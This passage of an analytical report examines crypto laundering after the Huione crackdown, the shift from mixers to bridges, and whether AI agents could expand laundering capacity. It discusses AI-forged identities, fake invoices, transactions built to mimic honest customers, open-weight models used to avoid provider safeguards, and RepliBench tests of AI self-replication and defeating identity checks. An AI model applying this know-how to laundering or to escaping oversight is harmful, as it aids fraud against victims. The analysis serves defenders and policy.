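Huione ran both a guarantee market on Telegram and a payments business, Huione Pay, and different measures affected each. On May 1, 2025, the US Treasury named the group a primary money laundering concern and proposed cutting it off from US banks. Treasury finalized the cutoff in October. Also in May, Telegram removed many of the market's channels and accounts, and the market announced it was closing.

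The vendors carried on elsewhere, since most already advertised on several markets. They could move to markets such as Tudou Guarantee, a rival in which Huione owned a stake. A vendor who moved could lose ratings and perhaps a deposit, but kept the mules, accounts and brokers used for laundering. Telegram's removals closed a meeting place, and d for the vendors' business was probably close to 1.

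Huione Pay also kept operating for months, though it should have been harder to replace because it held and moved customers' money. Customers of the exchange OKX were still receiving money from it after the Treasury's announcement. Global Ledger identified wallets associated with Huione among the destinations of money from the $1.7 million hack of the blockchain company Seedify in September.

Huione Pay took in about $73 billion of the $103 billion that TRM Labs counted at Chinese-language escrow services in 2025. If Huione Pay had disappeared and none of its customers had moved to another service, the remaining services would still have handled about $30 billion. If they had taken on half of its business, the network would have lost about $36 billion a year, or 35 percent. The annual total can't show which scenario is closer to what happened, because it combines the months before and after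 each measure.

Other signs from 2026 do not suggest a severe shortage. According to Michael Barnhart, Chinese launderers took on money from the Binance theft within days, a year after the Treasury finished cutting Huione off. They may have charged more than before or had to wait for capital. An increase in fees over that year would be the best evidence that closing Huione had permanently removed capacity.

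### From mixers to bridges

Hackers can also launder stolen cryptocurrency without a mixer. According to Global Ledger, they sent $2.01 billion through bridges in 2025, about half of everything stolen, compared with $650 million through mixers and privacy services. But one theft, from Bybit, accounted for $1.38 billion of the bridge total. The table separates the Bybit theft from the others, using amounts calculated from Global Ledger's published totals and percentages.

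| 2025 thefts | Stolen | Through bridges | Through mixers and privacy services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit | $1.46 billion | $1.38 billion | Little, if any |
| Others, January to June | About $1.5 billion | About $120 million | Up to $339 million |
| July to December | About $1.0 billion | $511 million | About $311 million |

Excluding the Bybit hack, hackers moved similar amounts through bridges and mixers over the year, but the share of stolen money that crossed a bridge rose from about 8 percent in the first half of the year to about 50 percent in the second. The same money can count in both columns, since hackers often send it across a bridge and then into a mixer.

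Sanctions are unlikely to have caused that shift, because bridges gained most after the Treasury had delisted the largest mixer. The size of the thefts may be a better explanation. In 2024, hackers sent about $763 million through mixers and privacy services, half of what they stole in the 25 largest hacks. The amount mixed in 2025 was slightly lower, although Global Ledger found that total thefts had roughly doubled, to $4.04 billion.

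The Bybit thieves may have used bridges because their haul was too large for a mixer to hide. If they had put their $1.46 billion into Tornado Cash on top of the $2.05 billion it received that year, their money would have made up more than 40 percent of deposits, with little other money to hide it among. The sanctions, which were still in force at the time of the theft, had reduced those other deposits. But the thieves may also have preferred bridges because they were faster.

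Bridges conceal less than a well-used mixer, especially when the sums are large, and some now check addresses with tracing firms or block known thieves. Andriy Velykyy, who runs the bridge company Allbridge, told Global Ledger that moving funds between blockchains now carries "a lot more visibility and risk than it used to." He has a commercial reason to say so, but direct transfers from hacks to exchanges fell from $453 million in the first half of 2025 to $77 million in the second, which suggests that thieves worried their coins would be recognized. The size of the Bybit hack may explain part of that fall.

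The Bybit thieves cashed out nearly all of their money despite that visibility. Buyers and brokers who would take traceable coins mattered more to them than a mixer did. Yev Broshevan of the security company Hacken told Global Ledger that one North Korean hacking group relies heavily on Tornado Cash, while another never uses a mixer and sends its money mainly through exchanges.

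## Whether AI agents could do the laundering themselves

Software already moves stolen coins between blockchains faster than most investigators can follow, but the Bybit thieves still needed brokers and buyers to convert their coins into ordinary money. An AI agent would add laundering capacity only if it could do work that criminals don't have enough people to do.

Laundering consists of several tasks, and the money usually has to pass through most of them. If Cᵢ is the value that task i can handle in a month, the capacity of the whole route is

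C = min(C₁, C₂, …, Cₙ)

If a gang can move $100 million a month between wallets but has accounts that can receive only $4 million a month, it can cash out only $4 million a month, even if it moves the coins ten times as fast.

### Seven tasks

| Task | What ordinary software can do | What AI could add | What still needs a person or institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving funds between wallets | Almost all of it | New routes when a service closes or blocks funds | Traders and services with enough coins to swap |
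| Opening accounts | Fill in applications | False identities and documents | A firm that accepts the customer |
| Passing repeat identity checks | Very little | New documents and answers to questions | A firm that keeps the account open |
| Recruiting and managing mules | Send messages and schedule payments | Conversations with recruits in many languages | Account holders, whether willing or deceived |
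| Inventing business records | Fill in templates | Invoices, letters and websites that agree with each other | A bank or accountant who believes them |
| Negotiating with brokers | Post offers and hold deposits | Bargaining with many brokers at once | A broker with capital and a reason to trust the seller |
| Collecting cash | Plan routes | Little | Someone to carry the banknotes |

AI could help most with laundering tasks that consist of writing and conversation, and least with moving cryptocurrency, which ordinary programs already do well, and collecting cash, which someone has to do in person.

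### What investigators have seen

In August 2026 TRM Labs wrote that it had not yet seen AI used to launder ransomware proceeds on a blockchain, and had found no evidence of AI being used to launder or cash out drug money. But it had seen criminals offer AI-made identity documents for opening exchange accounts, as well as help with the checks an exchange makes before releasing frozen coins. FinCEN had warned of such a service in 2024.

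According to TRM, specialists compete for this business on high-level cybercrime forums, so they presumably have paying customers. But sellers on such forums also cheat, as Herley and Florêncio argued about sellers of stolen credentials, so a sale doesn't show that the account passed its checks or how much money moved through it.

AUSTRAC's *Money laundering update 2026* (2026), from Australia's anti-laundering regulator and financial intelligence agency, reports that criminals increasingly use AI to invent identities, forge documents and launder the proceeds of scams. The agency's head, Brendan Thomas, said in AUSTRAC's announcement that technology was in some cases automating "what used to be manual laundering techniques." "Technology" could include ordinary software.

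TRM and AUSTRAC agree about false identities and documents. Their statements about moving money differ but don't conflict, because they concern different crimes. TRM was writing about ransoms and drug money, while AUSTRAC was writing about scams, whose proceeds often pass through bank accounts that a blockchain firm can't see. AUSTRAC drew on information from government agencies and industry, but it described no specific case and didn't say how much money AI helped to launder.

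The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) also has firmer evidence about false identities than about laundering by agents. Its *Horizon Scan*, published in December 2025, describes a jurisdiction where criminals opened bank accounts with partly stolen, partly artificial identities. In another case, stock-market fraudsters used deepfakes to authenticate cryptocurrency wallets, which made the real owners harder to find. FATF calls laundering run entirely by AI agents a potential risk and illustrates it with four scenarios. It says that several scenarios come from real cases but doesn't say which, so the four can't show that agents already launder money.

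FATF's *Virtual Assets* (2026) calls AI an emerging risk at every stage from fraud to laundering. Its real cases involve fake job interviews, which criminals used to steal more than $1 million in cryptocurrency. On laundering, it says only that criminals may use AI to plan how stolen money moves. *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), a report on an October summit organized by the Global Coalition to Fight Financial Crime, says that criminals rent "fraud kits, laundering services, and AI agents," which doesn't show whether the agents do any laundering.

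| Source | Already happening | Possible or expected |
|---|---|---|
| TRM Labs, August 2026 | AI-made identity papers for exchange accounts; help with releasing frozen coins | Scammers who work more efficiently at every stage of a fraud |
| AUSTRAC, May 2026 | False identities, forged documents, laundering of scam proceeds | Less need for human helpers in some cases |
| FATF, December 2025 | False identities at banks and wallet providers | Agents that run whole laundering operations |
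| FATF, July 2026 | Deepfake job interviews that lead to theft | AI that plans the movement of stolen money |
| GCFFC, October 2026 | AI that defeats identity checks; agents for rent | Not listed |

AI companies can see some criminal use by reviewing how customers use their models. The cases TRM relays from Anthropic and Google involve hacking, malware, extortion and the sale of ransomware. Anthropic has also described North Korean workers who used its model to get and keep jobs, which is closer to laundering because the workers need false identities. But a company can't monitor a launderer who runs another developer's model on a private computer, so a lack of laundering cases in these companies' reports is weak evidence that launderers don't use AI.

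### Whether AI laundered the Binance money

The launderers of the Binance money moved funds to a new wallet every 25 seconds, according to Elliptic. At that pace they would use 3,456 wallets a day and reach the 12,000 that Elliptic counted in about three and a half days. The 40,000 transactions average just over three per wallet. A short program could keep up this pace for days, which would be impossible by hand.

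Elliptic's Tom Robinson described the laundering as "on autopilot," but he thought this was probably automation under human oversight, not an AI agent. Greig also quotes Elliptic's observation that the timing looked programmed. Pierce Vaughn describes programs that start the next stage when money arrives, which fits Robinson's view because a program can follow that rule without AI.

Using a language model to decide each payment could make the work less reliable. If it sent one payment in a thousand to the wrong address, 40,000 transactions would include 40 mistakes that nobody could reverse. A launderer would do better to have a model write and test a program once, then let the program make the payments.

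So regular timing can't rule out AI altogether. An AI agent might have written the program or chosen the route, and the transactions would look the same as if a person had. A sudden change of route after an unexpected freeze would reveal more about who or what was in charge, though a skilled person with good software could also react quickly. Seized computers or messages between the launderers would be better evidence.

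Whoever designed the system, moving the stolen money quickly did not cash it out. Three weeks later, most of it was either frozen or still in wallets tied to the theft. An agent that avoided more freezes would have reduced k, the share lost on the way, but to increase C it would also have needed to find more people willing and able to buy the coins.

### False identities instead of mules

If a gang applies for accounts with false identities instead of recruiting mules, its monthly capacity is

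C = n × p × v

where n is the number of applications in a month, p is the share that leads to an open account, and v is again the amount each account passes before someone closes it.

Suppose firms accept 5 percent of account applications submitted by software, and watch new customers so closely that each account moves only $5,000 before it closes. A gang that wants to launder $4 million a month would need 800 accounts, and so 16,000 applications. Recruiting 800 people every month would be difficult, but software could submit 16,000 applications. The gang could then launder more by submitting more applications, and a shortage of mules would no longer limit it.

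This works only if p and v stay high as n rises, and there is some reason to doubt that they would. Forgeries made in the same way can resemble each other, so a bank that finds one can look for the rest. Finding one mule with genuine papers doesn't expose unrelated mules in this way. FATF describes a bank that asked a company with suspicious payments for photographs of its premises. The bank's image-checking system found that the background closely resembled a forged document from another high-risk customer.

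Repeat checks also favor real people. If a false identity has a 50% chance of passing each check, and the results are independent, only one in 16 will pass four checks. A mule can pass all four with the same genuine documents. In practice the results aren't independent, since a forgery that gets past a firm's software once will probably do so again. A second check is therefore more useful if it tests for something different from the first.

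The available evidence does not suggest that false identities have replaced mules at banks. Criminals rarely used fake documents to open the mule accounts in the Lloyds data, and most of those accounts were more than a year old. The price Russian mule networks paid for real people's bank cards had risen about sixfold by the end of 2024, and they would have had little reason to pay it if cheap forgeries had worked as well. Forgeries have probably improved since then, so more recent card prices would be better evidence.

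Exchanges may be more exposed, because many accept customers remotely from around the world. The Binance account in the name of a woman in Myanmar moved about $222,000 a month, 44 times as much as the $5,000 account in the example. With accounts like that, the gang would need 360 applications a month at the same 5 percent success rate. Perfect forgeries would raise that rate to 100 percent at most, multiplying the gang's capacity by 20. An exchange's failure to question large payments could therefore help launderers more than any improvement in their forgeries.

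### Managing mules, paperwork and brokers

AI could help recruiters hold more conversations, but it can't increase the number of people available to recruit. In the Irish survey, almost half of young adults said someone had already approached them about using their account. Sending more messages could at most roughly double the number reached in that group. Any further increase in recruitment would have to come from persuading a larger share of them or recruiting the same people again.

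In one of FATF's scenarios, AI agents recruit and manage mules and spread payments across hundreds of the mules' accounts, laundering millions of dollars a month. The amount per account is about the same as for the invented gang, which moves $4 million through 200 accounts. The agents take over the controller's work, but the operation still needs hundreds of accounts.

Replacing the controllers would not save much money. Suppose a controller earns $5,000 a month and manages 50 accounts that together move $1 million a month. The controller costs 0.5 percent of the money, while the mules take 10 percent. An agent might be worth more for its speed, if it moved payments on before banks could freeze them, but criminals can often do this already. More than half of the money that reached known mule accounts at Lloyds left within an hour.

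Official accounts of large frauds still describe operations that depend on many people. FATF's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* says a growing number of schemes include laundering from the start, using mules, nominee accounts and accounts bought from other people. FinCEN (2026) identified nearly $13 billion linked to suspected investment scams run from overseas scam centers, and says the groups behind these scams use "vast networks of criminal actors." AI could make such a network easier to coordinate without making it much smaller.

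False business records could have a larger effect by increasing the amount each account can pass. A bank that would question $60,000 arriving in a student's account might accept the same sum in a company's account if the invoices looked right. If convincing paperwork raised v from $20,000 to $60,000, the gang's 200 accounts could pass $12 million instead of $4 million. Criminals already seem to value business accounts for this reason, since current accounts in Indore sold for about seven times as much as savings accounts.

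AUSTRAC, Australia's anti-laundering regulator, expects AI to make shell companies and fake trade look more like real business. Since July 1, 2026, the country's anti-laundering rules have also covered lawyers, accountants and firms that set up companies, so more people now have a duty to question such paperwork. Forged invoices alone won't satisfy an accountant who asks to speak to the supplier, although an agent might be able to impersonate the supplier. Delivery records, tax filings and payments to staff are harder to fake because other organizations hold their own copies.

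An agent could also bargain with dozens of brokers at once. If this reduced the discount on stolen coins from 15 to 13 percent, k would fall, but the brokers wouldn't have any more capital. A broker also has to trust that the coins and the payment will arrive. Guarantee markets already provide some of that trust by holding deposits, and an agent with enough money could presumably leave a deposit just as a person could.

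Cash is the hardest form of money for an agent to handle. An agent could plan a courier's trip, but would still have to pay someone to make it. Criminals avoid this cost if they can spend bank money or cryptocurrency directly.

### What tests of AI agents measured

*RepliBench*, a 2025 set of 86 tasks from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests some of the same skills for a different purpose. It measures whether an AI system could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help, which would require obtaining money and accounts. The researchers found that five leading models could do many parts of the work, such as renting computing power, but struggled to pass identity checks.

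The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes several of these tasks. In one, the model must create a bitcoin wallet and send a payment. In another, it must sign up for a cloud computing account with simulated confirmation messages. In a third, it must get a fabricated identity past a simple identity check. A model that can do this might still fail to get past a bank, which may ask for more evidence later and can monitor how the customer uses the account.

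Failure in 2025 is also a poor guide to what models can do now. *RepliBench* found that models were improving rapidly. Agents also did far better at stealing from smart contracts in June 2026 than in March, though the cases were different. Neither of those tests involved laundering the proceeds.

A useful laundering test would run for weeks in a simulated financial system where banks close accounts and ask new questions, and brokers change their prices. Researchers could measure how much money the agent successfully laundered and how often it needed a person's help. A model might do well at every separate task and still fail this test, because one inconsistent answer could expose accounts it had spent weeks preparing.

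### How defenders could respond

Banks and governments also use AI. El Khoury reports that several countries are investing in machine learning to spot unusual cross-border payments, with guidance from the International Monetary Fund. TRM Labs, which sells such tools, says AI can group wallets and trace money across blockchains in minutes, work that used to take days. GCFFC reports that regulators in Rwanda and Mexico are building agents that find scam websites and collect evidence.

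False alarms limit what better detection can achieve. Suppose a bank has 10 million accounts, of which 10,000 belong to mules. A system that catches 90 percent of the mules and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest customers will flag 9,000 mules and 99,900 honest customers. Fewer than one in 12 alerts would be correct, and freezing all those accounts would cause the kind of harm seen in Thailand. If AI cut the false alarm rate to 0.1 percent, nearly half of the alerts would be correct, and the bank could act on them much faster.

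Launderers could respond by training their own models to imitate honest customers. FATF warns that they might use records of normal payments to create transactions that look genuine. This would make each account last longer, but the account could pass only as much money as an ordinary customer would. If that is $3,000 a month, laundering $4 million in a month would take about 1,330 accounts, compared with 200 if each passed $20,000. Businesses can receive larger sums without looking unusual, which is another reason false business records matter.

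Model providers can refuse to help with laundering, close accounts and report what they find. These measures work best when a request is plainly criminal, but much of a launderer's work, such as writing invoices and scheduling payments, looks ordinary. A launderer can also avoid the provider by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own hardware. FATF warns that criminals may do this to get around commercial services' safeguards. The best open-weight models are less capable than the best commercial ones, but forging an invoice doesn't require the best model.

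Banks and exchanges can still require a real owner for any account that an agent uses. FATF's standards require them to identify customers from reliable, independent information and to assess the risks of new technology. These duties still apply when an agent controls the account. In December 2025, FATF noted that there was no consistent or enforceable global standard for regulating AI, but ordinary customer checks don't depend on one.

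A rule could require every AI agent's account to have a named, accountable owner. An honest company would name someone the bank could question if its agent made a suspicious payment, but a launderer would name a mule or a false identity. If firms could recognize false identities, launderers would still need mules, though the rule would not make mules any scarcer.

The rule does not cover unhosted wallets, whose keys an agent can hold without involving a bank or exchange. Many governments have also made little progress with decentralized finance, meaning trading and lending services run largely by software. In FATF's 2026 survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions had not identified any such service on their territory that FATF's standards should cover, and only two had licensed or registered any. FATF also found that some offshore exchanges had lowered their identity requirements to attract customers.

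Lax providers can weaken freezes as well as identity checks. After a stablecoin issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet linked to a Cambodian financial group, the group launched its own dollar stablecoin and advertised it as immune to freezing. An agent could hold and move such coins without interference. But it would have to find people willing to accept them, and anyone who wanted to convert them to ordinary money would still need a bank, an exchange or a broker with cash.

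### Where the limit would move

AI could plausibly make documents, recruitment messages, account management and route planning cheap. The table uses invented figures to show how this might change a gang's monthly laundering capacity if the number of real account holders and the brokers' capital stayed the same.

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Moving coins between wallets | $100 million | $1 billion |
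| Managing accounts | $6 million | $60 million |
| Passing money through 200 accounts | $4 million | $12 million |
| Selling to brokers | $10 million | $10 million |
| Whole route (C) | $4 million | $10 million |

Most of the improvement in this example does not raise capacity (C). Better paperwork lets each account pass more money, which raises C by a factor of two and a half, at which point the brokers' capital becomes the limit. If AI improved only the movement of coins and the management of accounts, C would stay at $4 million. If false identities also worked well enough to replace mules, the number of accounts would matter even less, but the gang would still need more brokers or richer ones to raise C further.

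Brokers might not limit laundering for long, because they could use their profits to buy more coins, and higher fees could attract others with money to invest. How far brokering could grow would depend on how many people want cryptocurrency or foreign money and will ignore where it came from. AI might help brokers find these buyers, but it couldn't give the buyers more money to spend.

Account closures would be the best early evidence of a change. Banks and exchanges could report how many closed accounts belonged to real people, how many were opened under false identities, and how much money passed through each kind before it was closed. If the total rose and a growing share of it passed through accounts with false identities, AI would be adding to criminals' capacity to launder money. If firms only caught more forged applications before any money moved, criminals would be trying harder but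 not necessarily laundering more.

Prices would help show whether agents were replacing mules. If they were, the price of a rented account should fall even as criminals launder more. If agents were replacing only the mules' controllers, laundering might become faster while mules' pay stayed the same or rose. A fall in mules' pay would not be enough evidence on its own, because hardship can also bring in more people who will accept less.

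Police could look for the same change in the laundering groups they break up. If a group laundered ten times as much as its predecessors with the same number of mules and couriers, and police found on its computers that agents did the work, that would be strong evidence that AI had raised capacity. If the group had needed ten times as many mules, it would have used AI to run a larger business that still depended on people.
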